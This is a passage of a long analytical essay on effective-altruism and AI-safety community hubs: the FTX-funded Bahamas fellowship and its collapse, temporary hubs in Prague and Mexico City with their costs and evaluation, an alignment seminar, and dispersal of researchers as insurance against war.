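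Most of these were reasons for a crypto company to be in Nassau, the capital. Friendly rules for crypto exchanges don't help someone writing a thesis on pandemics, and people who leave after six months are unlikely to gain much influence over a country. One reader gave the better reason that the community would be next to the richest company in effective altruism. GiveWell had moved to San Francisco in 2013 for much the same reason.

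Readers argued most about prices. One had heard from a friend that groceries and restaurants cost 20 to 50 per cent more than in the Bay Area. Another found a website that listed groceries in Nassau as 22 per cent cheaper than in San Francisco and restaurants as 6 per cent cheaper, but eventually guessed that food cost about the same in both places. The first offered to find money for any fellow put off by the cost, because they thought it silly to lose people over food bills when the head of a billion-dollar trading firm was reading the applications herself.

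Another commenter worried about a "town/gown" divide, like the one between students and residents in some university towns, and hoped the community would include Bahamians. A critic called it "insanely tone-deaf" for a movement that preached moral rigour to send people to a Caribbean island because it was friendly to crypto. A doctor in Ottawa with two young children asked where the community would live, whether there was a suitable school nearby, and who could tell newcomers how to find a dentist or a babysitter. Nobody replied to her under the announcement. Unlike a fellowship of a few months, a hub that wants people to settle needs schools.

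### Who came

Nobody seems to have published how many people came, or a list of what they worked on. In December 2021 Ellison expected the hub to be busiest from late January to late May 2022. By March enough people had arrived that *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* remarked on it. The total was probably higher than the planned 10 to 25 fellows, because others came as visitors.

One of the visitors was Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI. *A personal reflection on SBF* (So8res, 2023), which Soares posted under his username, describes a brief stop at the FTX offices in early 2022, when he was in the country on other business. He went to see people connected with the Future Fund, which the foundation had started that February to make large grants for humanity's long-term prospects. A reader of the fellowship announcement had a friend who had visited in late 2021 and spoke very well of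 both the Bahamas and FTX. These brief accounts don't show whether anyone did better work in Nassau than at home.

FTX's own staff are much better documented than the fellows, whose lives were probably quite different. *Behind the scenes of how ‘effective altruism’ went to die* (Chow, 2024) follows an analyst who joined the company partly because she believed in effective altruism. FTX housed her first in a four-star hotel and then in a $6.75 million apartment at the Albany, a resort with a golf course and a marina for very large yachts. She grew lonely, and the psychiatrist Bankman-Fried had put on the payroll told her that everyone at FTX felt the same. Many employees worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Natalie Tien, the company's head of public relations, said it was hard to get away from colleagues: "Your colleagues became your friends, enemies, roommates, and your social circle."

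Quitting FTX could mean losing a home, a social circle and a reason to be in the Bahamas. Claire had feared something similar if MIRI moved to the countryside.

The worry about living apart from Bahamians also seems to have been justified, at least for senior staff. *FTX inner circle had gilded, isolated lives in Bahamas resort* (Saacks, 2022) describes Bankman-Fried and his lieutenants living in a penthouse at a secluded resort surrounded by equestrian trails. FTX did spend money elsewhere on the islands. Fortune (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried donated masks and Covid tests worth $1.4 million and paid for a free gospel concert to support hurricane relief. Whether the fellows had Bahamian friends is unknown.

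### The collapse

In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the company could not pay them. It had lent their deposits to Alameda, which had lost heavily on crypto trades. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. According to IOL, its lawyers later estimated that more than a million people and businesses had lost money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the bankruptcy filing.

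The FTX Foundation closed the same month. The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, resigned and told grantees that they deeply regretted the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" many were now in. On 13 November, in *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022) offered the fund's grantees bridging grants of less than $10,000 each from what they called a small budget.

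There is no comparable account of what happened to the fellows. If the first round ran as planned, most of them had left by the summer, about five months before the collapse. In June 2022 someone asked under the announcement whether the fellowships were still running and got no reply there. The community may therefore have already shrunk before FTX failed. Fellows who had kept jobs with other employers would have lost little except the chance to return. The people in the most trouble were probably those with Future Fund grants, many of whom had never been to the Bahamas.

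FTX's office emptied at once. In a letter to his former staff, Bankman-Fried wrote that "our old home is an empty warehouse of monitors". A manager at Crypto Isle, a shared office for crypto entrepreneurs in Nassau, described overall shock to a reporter and wondered how many people who had worked hard when FTX arrived had suffered for it.

FTX and the people around it spent several hundred times as much on property in the Bahamas as the first fellows' stipends would have cost, even by the lower of two estimates. Inquirer Business' *Bankman-Fried's FTX, parents bought Bahamas property worth $121 million* (2022), a Reuters investigation, found at least 19 purchases in official records over two years by FTX, its senior executives and Bankman-Fried's parents. Lawyers for the bankrupt company put its spending on homes and holiday properties for senior staff at $300 million, according to ABI's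 *Bankman-Fried's FTX, Senior Staff, Parents Bought Bahamas Property Worth $300 Million*. In a court filing that ThePrint quotes, John Ray, who took over as chief executive, said he understood that FTX had used company funds to buy homes for employees and advisers. The Real Deal (2024) reported that the new managers were preparing to sell a portfolio worth about $220 million.

The planned headquarters would have given the hub a permanent centre. In January 2022 FTX announced a $60 million campus on the north side of Nassau, with a gym, a 38-room hotel and room for 1,000 people, more than three times its staff. The prime minister, Philip Davis, stood beside Bankman-Fried at the groundbreaking in April and spoke of about 400 jobs for Bahamians. Schwartz visited the site in November and found that construction had never begun. "We set up a toilet," an employee of the building contractor told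 him. A security guard said that the full crew had stopped coming about two months earlier, well before customers rushed to withdraw their money.

The Bahamas remained open to crypto companies. According to Blockworks' *FTX?*, the government continued with its digital asset plans during Bankman-Fried's trial. Ellison's main reason for the location therefore still applied after FTX collapsed, but it had never been much of a reason for effective altruists to live there. Nobody seems to have reported a continuing community.

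### What money could and couldn't do

FTX's money solved the coordination problem that the rationalists had failed to solve in 2020. In the game in which ten organisations each score 14 points in city A, the first to move to city B drops to 8, so a funder can make that move worthwhile by offering slightly more than 6 points. The second organisation needs slightly more than 4, the third slightly more than 2, and the fourth almost nothing, after which the others follow without payment. A small subsidy can therefore start a large move if people trust it to last until the fourth organisation arrives. FTX also had an advantage over most funders because its own employees were already in the Bahamas as neighbours for new arrivals.

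But the game assumes that city B is worth 8 points to each organisation by itself. Suppose 6 of those points come from the funder, which pays for housing and makes grants, and the funder then goes bankrupt. City B is now worth 2 points, while city A is still worth 5. If four organisations have moved, each of them gets 5 points by staying in B and 11 by going back to A. The hub survives without its funder only if at least seven of the ten have moved. Four would be enough if city B were worth 8 points by itself. FTX had attracted perhaps a few dozen effective altruists to Nassau, most for a few months, while several hundred rationalists alone lived around Berkeley.

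The same few people also controlled nearly everything that made the Bahamas attractive. Ellison, who had read the fellowship applications, helped run the trading firm and sat on the foundation's board, whose other members were also FTX insiders (Fortune, 2022). FTX rented office space to other crypto companies, which hoped to benefit from being near it. A second source of income could have reduced this dependence only if it had been independent of FTX, so a crypto start-up that rented its desks from FTX would have helped little.

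When Kodak declined, Rochester's remaining inventors became less productive, even though the city still had other high-tech employers. Nassau had no employer besides FTX that could have kept effective altruists there.

Someone deciding whether to move to Nassau could have learned that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for breaking agreements, but probably not that he was committing fraud. Soares had known him in Berkeley, where Soares and Alameda's staff had for a while worked in the same building. Several of Soares's friends had left Alameda in 2018 after a bitter conflict, and one had warned other people in the community to no effect. In 2021 Soares told a friend that he was a little wary of Bankman-Fried. But when a crypto trader asked him in early November 2022 whether FTX had stolen its customers' money, he said he would be quite surprised if it had. Whatever Bankman-Fried's character,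 people considering the move could easily have seen that the whole hub depended on him.

### Hubs that lost the same money

FTX's collapse also took money from places where effective altruists already lived, and those communities survived. Comments on *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* describe how the Lightcone team in Berkeley had received FTX money and had bought a run-down hotel to turn into a venue, office and community space. The team closed its older office a few months after the collapse but was running the LessOnline gathering by 2024. The Future Fund had given about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, which is now planning for growth.

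In July 2022, the FTX Foundation gave $4.5 million towards buying a castle in the Czech Republic for a summer programme on rationality. The gift later became part of FTX's bankruptcy proceedings, according to a news report quoted by Balloon Juice. A bankruptcy court can demand the return of such gifts, even if the group that received the money may have already spent it. But effective altruists' presence in the country did not depend on the castle, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was still funding a Czech group in September 2023. Mexico City also lost some planned activities.

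These places had people who lived there for other reasons, and most of them could turn to Coefficient Giving for funding. But Coefficient Giving supported so many of them that if it stopped making grants, organisations in Berkeley, London and many smaller cities would all lose money at the same time, despite being far apart. Their staff could at least look for other work without leaving the city.

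A second funder makes a hub much more secure if the two are likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of failing in any year, and either could support the hub alone. A hub with one funder then has a 59 per cent chance of keeping its funding for five years, and a hub with two has an 83 per cent chance, even if nobody replaces the first to fail. Two crypto billionaires would give much less protection, because a fall in crypto prices could ruin both.

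### How far the failure generalises

The Bahamas hub is weak evidence against new hubs in general. The first fellows arrived about ten months before FTX collapsed, which is too short to show whether they would have stayed, attracted others or done better work. The fraud at FTX is also irrelevant to whether Seattle or Singapore needs an AI safety office. Both cities have large employers and universities, and an engineer could stay there if the office closed.

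The failure does show a risk that most new hubs share to some degree. They depend on one donor at first, because a second funder usually wants to see a community before paying for it. EA Barcelona's organisers lost their funding at the end of 2025 without any fraud or bankruptcy. A funder can limit the damage by choosing a city where people would have other reasons to live and, as the FTX Foundation did, by letting them keep jobs with other employers. It can also commit money in advance for closing costs, though this would have been hard to promise with FTX's money, since a court might have taken it back.

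The EA Hotel in Blackpool, now called CEEALAR, gave people free or cheap housing years before FTX did, and it is still taking applicants. It lets residents extend their stays by up to three months at a time, to a maximum of a year, and pays some of them a stipend according to need. It has outlasted the Bahamas hub, and property in Blackpool is much cheaper. But people go there to work on a project for a while and then leave, as most of the FTX fellows were expected to do.

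## Temporary hubs in Prague and Mexico City

A *temporary hub* is a gathering of weeks or months in one city, with a shared office and often housing. In autumn 2022 organisers of such hubs in Prague and Mexico City tried to make short stays useful in themselves, whereas the FTX Foundation had wanted short stays in the Bahamas to grow into a lasting community.

The organisers in Prague called their temporary hub a season. A researcher in Warsaw who wants to attend two workshops in Prague a fortnight apart would normally go home in between. If she can get a desk and a cheap room in Prague, she may as well stay, and so may everyone else attending both workshops. Their presence then gives other people a reason to come. Something similar already happens around the big effective altruism conferences in London and San Francisco, but most visitors leave within days, and those who stay longer have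 no office and don't know who else is around.

A season also avoids part of the coordination problem that kept the rationalists in Berkeley. Participants know the dates in advance and go home at the end, so if few people come, they lose only one autumn.

### Prague's autumn seasons

Czech effective altruists and rationalists had shared an office in a teahouse since about 2016. By 2022 about 20 people in Prague worked full-time for organisations in the field, and the wider community had about a hundred members. The organisers thought few cities in continental Europe had a larger one. Someone in Berlin replied that a quick headcount there had found more than 30 full-time workers.

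In May 2022 most of the same organisers had run an effective altruism conference in Prague. They regretted that everyone left after the weekend, and decided that month to bring people back in September. They wanted to offer an alternative to Oxford and the Bay Area that mainland Europeans could reach more easily, and they saw a chance of funding, initially from the FTX Foundation. EU citizens could work in Prague freely, and people from many other countries could stay for three months without a visa. The organisers also thought the city suited people who found the competition for attention elsewhere distracting, and recommended Silicon Valley to anyone who felt too settled.

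Epistea (2023), the Prague organisation that ran the pilot, counted 25 long-term residents and more than 300 visitors between September and December 2022. Its director, Irena Kotíková, later put the number of residents at 27 and their average stay at 9.2 weeks, which works out to about 19 residents at a time over 13 weeks. With visitors, the building held 55 to 60 people at its peak. Many of the visitors probably came for a single event, since the Center for Applied Rationality alone ran four workshops with 137 participants.

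One reader of the first announcement worried that funders might pay several new hubs to draw people away from each other, as American states outbid one another for companies. The reader guessed that Prague would mostly attract people from nearby or people with no hub at all, and suggested giving priority to those with no hub. The leader of a small group far from any hub said this was true in their case, and that they had applied to spend time among other effective altruists without planning to move for good. A season also diverts people less than a permanent office, because someone who would otherwise have been in London misses at most three months there.

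Four months after deciding to go ahead, the organisers launched the season, the reorganised Epistea and a new building at the same time. One of the three was always getting too little attention. Residents said they had wanted clearer expectations. The organisers also learned that people who have just arrived from many countries share few habits, so someone has to set rules for everything from cleaning the kitchen to handling complaints. They thought they had been lucky to avoid serious trouble.

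For the second season, from 1 September to 10 December 2023, Epistea narrowed the subject from effective altruism in general to rationality and threats to human survival. In 2022 residents could come with almost any project, or without one if they had a decision to make. In 2023 Epistea wanted teams of three to five people who would work together for ten weeks, spend at least 20 hours a week on their project, and finish with a result such as a paper or a workshop. Epistea wrote in *New wind in rationality's sails* (2023) that it planned to invite 20 to 30 people, and the organisers later said on the Effective Altruism Forum that they expected 30 residents. Short-term visitors were also welcome, but the organisers had no money to support them.

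### Paying for the building

The seasons took place at Fixed Point, a five-storey house in a central district of Prague with up to 50 desks, a guesthouse with 10 beds, a garden and a gym. In 2022 Epistea subsidised everyone who worked there. From 2023 it charged €880 a month for a desk, lunches and use of the house, a price based on the monthly cost of running the building, according to Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023). People with less money could ask for a discount. One researcher, who had been travelling from place to place since the 2022 season, called it the best office they had ever used.

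A season can fill such a house for three months, but the house has to be paid for all year. Even if all 20 or so full-time workers in Prague had taken desks at full price, they would have filled less than half the building. Epistea therefore needed either a steady supply of visiting teams and events or a donor. It had no long-term funder for the house or for itself, and said it relied on project grants and fees from the groups it helped to run.

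No autumn season seems to have taken place after 2023. Epistea itself continued, and Open Philanthropy recommended $326,630 for it in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*. The grant was for a conference on the theory of AI alignment, so it is little evidence of whether the seasons continued. The effective altruism conference also returned to Prague that year, with extra events for early arrivals, according to *Apply now for EAGxPrague2025*.

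In 2026 organisers held gatherings at Hostačov, a sixteenth-century château about 70 minutes from Prague. Hostačov's *Programming from July through early September 2026* (2026) lists residencies, company retreats and weddings. One residency, for people working on AI and related questions, ran for three weeks in July. According to Hostačov's *An open residency* (2026), the organisers scheduled it around a summer school on AI in Prague so that people could attend both. *Residency · Convening · Festival* (2026), also from Hostačov, is an invitation to a further week with the Czech effective altruism group at the end of July. The château has published no results from the summer. Its finances look easier than Fixed Point's, because income from weddings can cover the weeks when no researchers come.

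### Three months in Mexico City

The organisers in Mexico City wanted to support the effective altruism community in Latin America by bringing people from abroad to live and work beside it. They planned to house about 35 people at a time from 1 November 2022 to 30 January 2023, according to *Mexico EA Fellowship* (2022). Twenty fellows would stay for the whole period, and visitors would take the other 15 places for two to four weeks each. Rooms, desks and weekday breakfasts and lunches would be free. In return, fellows would spend four to eight hours a month on community work, such as giving talks at universities or mentoring younger members. The organisers expected that most people from the United States, Europe and Latin America would not need a visa.

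The FTX Future Fund paid for the fellowship, and FTX filed for bankruptcy ten days after the fellowship opened. The organisers already had their grant, so the fellowship continued, but they cancelled the public talks and other events that would have brought in people from the city. In total, 11 fellows and 91 visitors from 25 countries took part.

The survey afterwards received about 40 responses. Participants were most satisfied with the choice of city (95 per cent) and least satisfied with the food (57.5 per cent). The rooms were noisy at night and the internet kept failing. Seventeen respondents gave ten out of ten when asked whether they would recommend the fellowship to a friend. One participant who had given a high mark warned against treating these scores as a measure of satisfaction, because any of his friends would love a month in Mexico City with the rent and air fare paid.

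Forty per cent of respondents, about 16 people, said they would consider moving to Mexico City if it had an established hub, but this doesn't show that any of them would move before one existed. The number who came back, or who stayed on in February, would be more informative.

### What it cost

The organisers reported 714 new connections between people at $371 each, or about $265,000 in total. Their accounts show a total of $332,596. The difference is almost exactly what they spent on the office and activities, so the lower total seems to leave these out. Including them, each connection cost $466.

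The organisers also reported a cost of $602 per participant per week, excluding flights. That figure matches full occupancy, with 35 people for 13 weeks. But they said participants stayed about four weeks on average, and 102 people staying four weeks each would have filled only about 90 per cent of the places. On that basis, the cost was $671 per participant per week, or $815 with flights. The accounts do not list the organisers' own pay separately, so the true cost may be higher.

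The participant who had questioned the survey also wrote that, for about $330,000, a funder could have hired eight full-time organisers in Latin America for a year at $40,000 each, and he thought residencies should have to beat that alternative. He had understood the fellowship as a way to help the Mexican community and turn the city into a hub, yet most participants were foreigners, and many, including him, had hardly met any Mexican effective altruists. He partly blamed himself for not seeking them out. He also thought it wasteful to rent both the housing and the office in one of the city's most expensive districts.

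The organisers replied that they had designed the fellowship to strengthen ties between Latin America and the rest of the movement, not only to serve the Mexican community. They said that people from poorer countries had made valuable contacts they could hardly have made elsewhere. They attributed the loss of the public events to FTX's collapse, which was beyond their control. They accepted that the programme was expensive but called the comparison unfair, because when they received the grant there was money for both residencies and organisers.

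This was probably true in the summer of 2022, and it is a good answer to anyone who blames the organisers for taking the grant, but it doesn't help a funder who has to choose now. In 2024 the Infrastructure Fund gave all the effective altruism groups it supported only slightly more in total than this one fellowship cost. The fellowship was also never likely to do much of an organiser's work. Twenty fellows giving four to eight hours a month for three months would have put in 240 to 480 hours, which one full-time organiser works in six to twelve weeks. Eleven fellows would have done about half as much, even if the public events had gone ahead. Only the fellowship's effect on the people who came could therefore justify its cost.

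The comparison with eight organisers also assumes that eight capable people in Latin America were ready to take the jobs, and that $40,000 each would cover their pay and their groups' expenses. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism had allowed $45,000 for pay and expenses together, and at that rate the money would have paid for seven organisers.

### Counting connections

The total of 714 is exactly seven times 102. The organisers probably took the average number of connections reported by survey respondents and multiplied it by the number of people who came. If those who didn't respond had made no connections, the total would be nearer 290, at more than $1,100 each. If two people who became friends both reported it, the total counts their friendship twice.

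Counting connections also gives a conversation in a queue the same weight as a month in the same house, which makes conferences look far better value than residencies. The first effective altruism conference in Latin America took place in Mexico City in January 2023, while the fellowship was still running, and *What has EAGxLatAm 2023 taught us* (2023) puts its cost at $225 per connection. Some people took part in both the conference and the fellowship, and could have counted the same person twice. The cost per connection fell to $83 in 2024, with 1,531 connections (*EAGxLATAM 2024 Retrospective*, 2024), and to roughly $70 in 2025, with about 1,714 (Ikta, Aguilar and colleagues, *EAGxCDMX 2025 Retrospective*, 2025). The 182 people at the 2025 conference made more than nine connections each in three days, while the fellows and visitors of 2022–23 made about seven each in a month.

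The organisers argued that the connections made through their programme were mostly close, which seems likely, but the figures don't show how close they were or how long they lasted. Another organiser commented that looking for concrete actions that resulted from connections had helped them judge their own programme, and asked whether any were known in this case. There seems to have been no answer.

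A better evaluation would ask participants a year later whom they were still in touch with, and count only pairs who named each other. It would also ask whether they had changed jobs or started projects together, and whether they would have done so anyway. To check the last answer, the organisers could put the same questions to applicants who had narrowly missed a place. The critic proposed looking at the Mexican community too, eight months on, to see whether anything there had changed. A hundred or so half-hour interviews would take one person only two or three weeks, including chasing people.

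### The office in La Condesa

A year after the fellowship, a different team brought people to Mexico City for the narrower purpose of studying catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) invited people to spend January and February 2024 at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), where each would work with a mentor and generally write a research report. The fellows worked in an office in La Condesa, an expensive district, and *Visit Mexico City in January and February* offered the spare desks to visitors.

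The team liked the office and, hoping to keep it for later fellowships, looked for other people to share it. In *Coworking space in Mexico City*, the team asked who might want a desk. The main room held about 17 people for work and 35 for talks. Several Mexican effective altruists objected. Sandra Malagon, who had announced the 2022–23 fellowship and answered its critic, wrote that local members had raised concerns about the place the year before. She thought that announcing a shared office on the movement's main forum would make it the country's main office for people in the field, whatever its founders intended. Her own fellowship had drawn a similar complaint about rich districts and the absence of Mexicans.

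Another member, who had visited the building when local people were looking for their own office, pointed to reviewers who had publicly accused it of classism and discrimination against Mexicans. She said it had few Mexican customers or staff. Local organisers had proposed almost the same project a year earlier and had ruled out La Condesa because it was expensive and hard for most people in the city to reach. She recalled that Aristizabal had thought their project unworkable, and that funders or organisers had then turned it down. She asked what had changed. A third commenter described anger in the city at foreign remote workers, whose arrival had pushed up costs and led restaurants to use less chilli and print their menus in English.

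Aristizabal replied that the fellowship was a university programme about AI and had never aimed to build an effective altruism community in Mexico. She and Fernandez were Colombian, and most of their close colleagues at ITAM were Mexican. She said the office was cheaper than it looked, because a more basic one would have needed another staff member to arrange food, furniture and talks. Fellows from several poor countries, some of whom spoke no Spanish, had found the district easy to get around. Nobody had told her of any discrimination during the programme, and she asked people to report any cases to her or to the movement's community health team.

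Malagon answered that she had never objected to the office for the fellows, only to opening it to everyone. The team later closed its request for interest, saying its plans were changing quickly.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Foreign researchers who stay for eight weeks want fast internet, good food and a safe street, and they seldom care whether local students can afford the coffee. An office for residents has to be cheap, easy to reach and welcoming. One building can serve both groups, but funders usually choose a temporary hub to suit the visitors. The second objector said that nearly all of her concerns had come up repeatedly since the first fellowship, which suggests that the local members' main grievance was that nobody had acted on them.

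### What an organiser learned

*Some intuitions about fellowship programs* is by Joel, who had run one residential fellowship and taken part in two others. He thinks such a programme works much better with 35 people than with 25, even for each participant. In the programme he ran, nearly all the good results that participants reported came from the half of the time when more than 30 people were there. Above that number, he writes, people started gathering spontaneously.

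A reader explained this by counting pairs. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 25 people make 300 and 35 make 595. This explains a steady rise in the value of the whole group, but not a threshold at 30, and each person's possible contacts rise only from 24 to 34. The threshold may be specific to Joel's programme, whose busiest weeks may also have had the most interesting guests.

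His practical advice is easier to follow. He wants organisers to tell everyone when the others arrive and leave, provide a common room away from the office, have a plan for illness, and hold some small event on an average day. A participant in Mexico City, writing during the fellowship, said the social life there was good but people lacked regular times to work on problems together. He had started a table of who was there and what they were working on, but had shared it late.

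Joel weakly suspects that a stay brings diminishing returns after about three months. The team from Manifold Markets, which runs a site for betting on future events, took part in his programme and called it "trajectory-changing". More than six months later they were still in touch with friends they had made there. They then held their own two-week gathering in Mexico City.

### A month of alignment theory

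The best follow-up so far comes from a seminar at Hostačov in spring 2026. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposed to gather about 35 people from 28 April to 28 May to study how to align an AI system much more capable than people. The organisers wanted participants to understand the problem well enough to work on it later or explain it to governments, and did not expect original research in a month. Thirty people came. An app listed the topics each participant was willing to teach, and participants learned mostly from one another, often at a whiteboard.

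AFFINE surveyed the participants a month after the seminar. On average, they were still in contact with 7.3 people from it and rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.1 out of 10. They had carried out most of the plans they made there. A number of participants worked or wanted to work on policy or public communication, and the organisers at first thought selecting them had been a mistake. Members of this group later said the seminar had been much more useful to them than policy events.

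Seven contacts after a month is a better result than seven connections at the end of a stay, because the participants had had time to lose touch. But a month is still short, and the participants had volunteered for something they knew they would enjoy. Their rating of 8 out of 10 for the seminar's long-term effect on their productivity was a forecast.

There is less evidence about other recent gatherings. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, for example, scheduled seven weeks in person from January to March 2026 but has published no results that would allow a comparison.

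### Cost per week

AFFINE's minimum budget was $179,520, or about $1,200 a week for each of 35 people or $1,400 for each of 30. This weekly cost is about twice the Mexican figure, but it includes staff and preparation. CEEALAR, the former EA Hotel in Blackpool, charges people who don't need a subsidy at least £30 a night for a room and vegan food.

| Stay | Cost or price per person per week | What it covers |
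|---|---|---|
| Mexico City, organisers' figure | $602 | Room, office, weekday meals, activities |
| Mexico City, four-week average stay | $815 | The same, and flights |
| AFFINE, minimum budget | $1,200–1,400 | Room, food, staff, preparation |
| Fixed Point, full price in 2023 | about €200 | Desk and lunches |
| CEEALAR, unsubsidised price | from £210 | Room and food |

The last two rows are prices, which may be lower than the actual cost of the stay. CEEALAR has 15 to 20 residents, well below the number Joel considers necessary, though many stay long enough to get to know each other without daily events. Blackpool is the obvious choice for someone who mainly needs a quiet room and some company. A funder who pays several times as much for a month in Mexico City or the Czech countryside is paying for the particular people the participant will meet.

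### What people take home

The extra work that participants do during their stay can't repay such sums. By Moretti's formula, someone who moves from a city with 5 people in their field to a group of 35 produces about 14 per cent more. Over four weeks that comes to about half a week's extra work, or $1,100 for a person whose work is worth $100,000 a year. This estimate is generous, because the people in Mexico City worked in many different fields. The fellowship cost $3,261 per participant, so the remaining $2,200 or so has to come from what happens after they leave.

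That bar is low, adding up to a little more than two years of one person's work across all 102 participants. If meeting someone there led two or three of them to start useful jobs a year earlier, or to start ones they would otherwise never have taken, the fellowship was worth its cost. Employing eight organisers for a year might still have done more good. The fellowship's organisers could settle most of the question by finding out what happened to the 102 participants.

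Career changes should last longest, because a new job keeps having effects after the friendships that led to it have faded. Friendships last for a while but need occasional meetings, such as those Vaniver flew to California for before LessWrong's revival. Knowledge stays with the person but quickly becomes outdated in a field that moves as fast as AI.

People lose access to a hub's job market when they leave. A programmer who returns to Lima after a month in Mexico City has no more employers within reach than before, and no one to join for lunch. The return may even hurt the group at home, as it did in Vancouver when members came back from workshops in the Bay Area. People who spent a season in Prague may also have lost interest in their own groups, though nobody seems to have asked them.

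A host city can also benefit after the visitors leave. Prague already had an office and several organisations before the first season, and its organisers gained experience they could use for later events. In Mexico City the annual conferences continued, and by 2025 their organisers were focusing on the community in Mexico and spending less on travel. Local members still had no office that they regarded as theirs.

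People who run temporary hubs often end up wanting permanent ones. Epistea tried to keep Fixed Point open all year, and the AI Futures team tried to keep its office in La Condesa. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and wants to set up a longer fellowship and eventually its own hub.

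## Dispersal as insurance against regional catastrophe

Permanent hubs in several cities could also protect the field from an event that disables the work done in one place. If every AI safety researcher lived around Berkeley, a war, an earthquake or a hostile government might stop nearly all their work at once. Some people conclude that part of the field should live elsewhere, even if everyone would do slightly better work in one place. Homeowners buy fire insurance for a similar reason, knowing they will probably pay more in premiums than they ever get back.

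### From suburbs to refuges

Around 2017, an effective altruist started collecting estimates of the chance of war in the United States and Britain. They had found nobody else in the movement doing this, and even a small chance of disruption to charities that save many lives seemed to them worth some hours of research. Readers mostly wanted to see the data first, and one suggested looking for protections that would also help other people.

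David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He cited a range of 0.02 to 7 per cent for the annual chance of an accidental full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. He suggested that effective altruists live in the suburbs, as he did, where a bomb was less likely to land and housing usually cost less. When someone asked whether New Zealand would be safer, Denkenberger said he thought changing countries was a big sacrifice to make for this risk alone.

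Living in the suburbs keeps the hub intact because colleagues still meet at the office, but the time they spend there limits the protection. Someone who spends 45 hours a week in the city centre is there 27 per cent of the time, so a home outside the target area removes at most about three quarters of the risk from a surprise attack.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the question urgent. *Nuclear attack risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, began with a writer who was considering leaving Britain and mainland Europe with some friends to work temporarily from somewhere like Morocco. One reader put the chance of nuclear war at about 5 per cent, but another thought this far too high and offered to bet against it. The first reader felt unsafe in the centre of any NATO city at any time, and wished MIRI would move out of Berkeley, where they thought its staff would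 die instantly if war broke out.

By that autumn many effective altruists planned to leave major cities if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. One member of the movement predicted that they would overreact, as many had to Covid, and would lose more to bad internet, isolation and constant news-reading than they gained in safety. This member thought people in San Francisco would be nearly as safe in Santa Rosa, a smaller city to the north, as in the mountains, with much less disruption. A reader was more troubled that people posted plans to save themselves while hardly anyone discussed how to prevent a war or help others survive one.

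Other proposals dealt with AI alignment researchers. A commenter wanted plans to evacuate them when war looked likely, or to move them permanently to safer places, with enough food to last for years. New Zealand came up because soot from burning cities might cause a nuclear winter, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests across the northern hemisphere. The commenter thought nuclear winter very unlikely and would have accepted refuges in the United States, since reaching New Zealand after a war would be hard.

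*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* sets out the fullest plan. It proposes archives of all alignment research, a list of researchers to evacuate first, and havens where they could keep working. The havens would have to be bought, funded and partly populated before any disaster, in places where farming or fishing could produce a surplus. The writer offered seed money but warned that there would probably be no public updates on the havens, so it is unclear whether any exist.

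### What a second hub buys

Suppose a hub has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year. Its chance of surviving ten years is 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent, so the chance of losing it in that time is 9.6 per cent. If the field instead divides equally between two such hubs with independent risks, the chance of losing both is 0.096 × 0.096, or 0.9 per cent. Real hubs share some dangers, so the table also shows a case in which the second hub has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed if the first is.

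| Arrangement | Chance of losing everyone | Chance of losing exactly half | Chance of losing nobody | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 9.6% | 0% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| Two independent hubs | 0.9% | 17.3% | 81.8% | 9.6% |
| Two linked hubs | 4.8% | 9.6% | 85.7% | 9.6% |

On average, the field loses the same share of its people in all three cases. Splitting replaces a chance of losing everyone with a larger chance of losing half, which is better only if the surviving half is worth more than half of the field. That could be true if the survivors worked on the most important problems first, or if they could train replacements who would otherwise have had no teachers. It is not true of ordinary output, because by Moretti's formula half of a cluster produces slightly less than half as much.

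Splitting also reduces output by 4.6 per cent, because people work in two half-size clusters. Let v be the value of the surviving half as a share of the whole divided field. If we count only what the field can do at the end of the ten years, one hub has an expected value of 0.904. Two independent hubs have an expected value of 0.954 × (0.818 + 0.173v), which is larger only if v is above 0.75.

| Yearly chance of losing a hub | Value the surviving half needs, independent hubs | Value the surviving half needs, linked hubs |
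|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Splitting never pays | Splitting never pays |
| 0.5% | 99% | Splitting never pays |
| 1% | 75% | 95% |
| 2% | 63% | 71% |

"Never pays" means that splitting would be a net loss even if half of the people were worth as much as all of them. If cluster size doesn't make people more productive, which Wiebe's corrections leave possible, splitting doesn't reduce output and is worthwhile as long as half of the people are worth more than 50 per cent of the whole group.

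A new hub would also add less than the table suggests, because the field is already split. A third independent hub would cut the chance of losing everyone from 0.9 to 0.09 per cent, a much smaller gain than from adding the second.

### The chance that war destroys a hub

In March 2022 eight forecasters with good track records estimated the nuclear risk of staying in London for a month. They chose London because many effective altruists live there and because it seemed especially exposed. Forecasting Newsletter's *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022) breaks down their combined estimate.

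| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear weapons within the month | 0.067% |
| If so, a weapon hits central London | 18% |
| If so, a well-informed person has failed to get out | 25% |
| If so, that person dies | 78% |
| All four together | About 24 in a million |

A person with 50 years left to live would lose about 10 hours of life on average by staying in London for the month. The forecasters advised against leaving because it could easily take away more time than that. Someone who worked 10 per cent less well from a rented cottage would lose the equivalent of 16 hours in a month of about 160 working hours. The forecasters thought the risk in San Francisco and most other major cities was between half and two thirds of London's.

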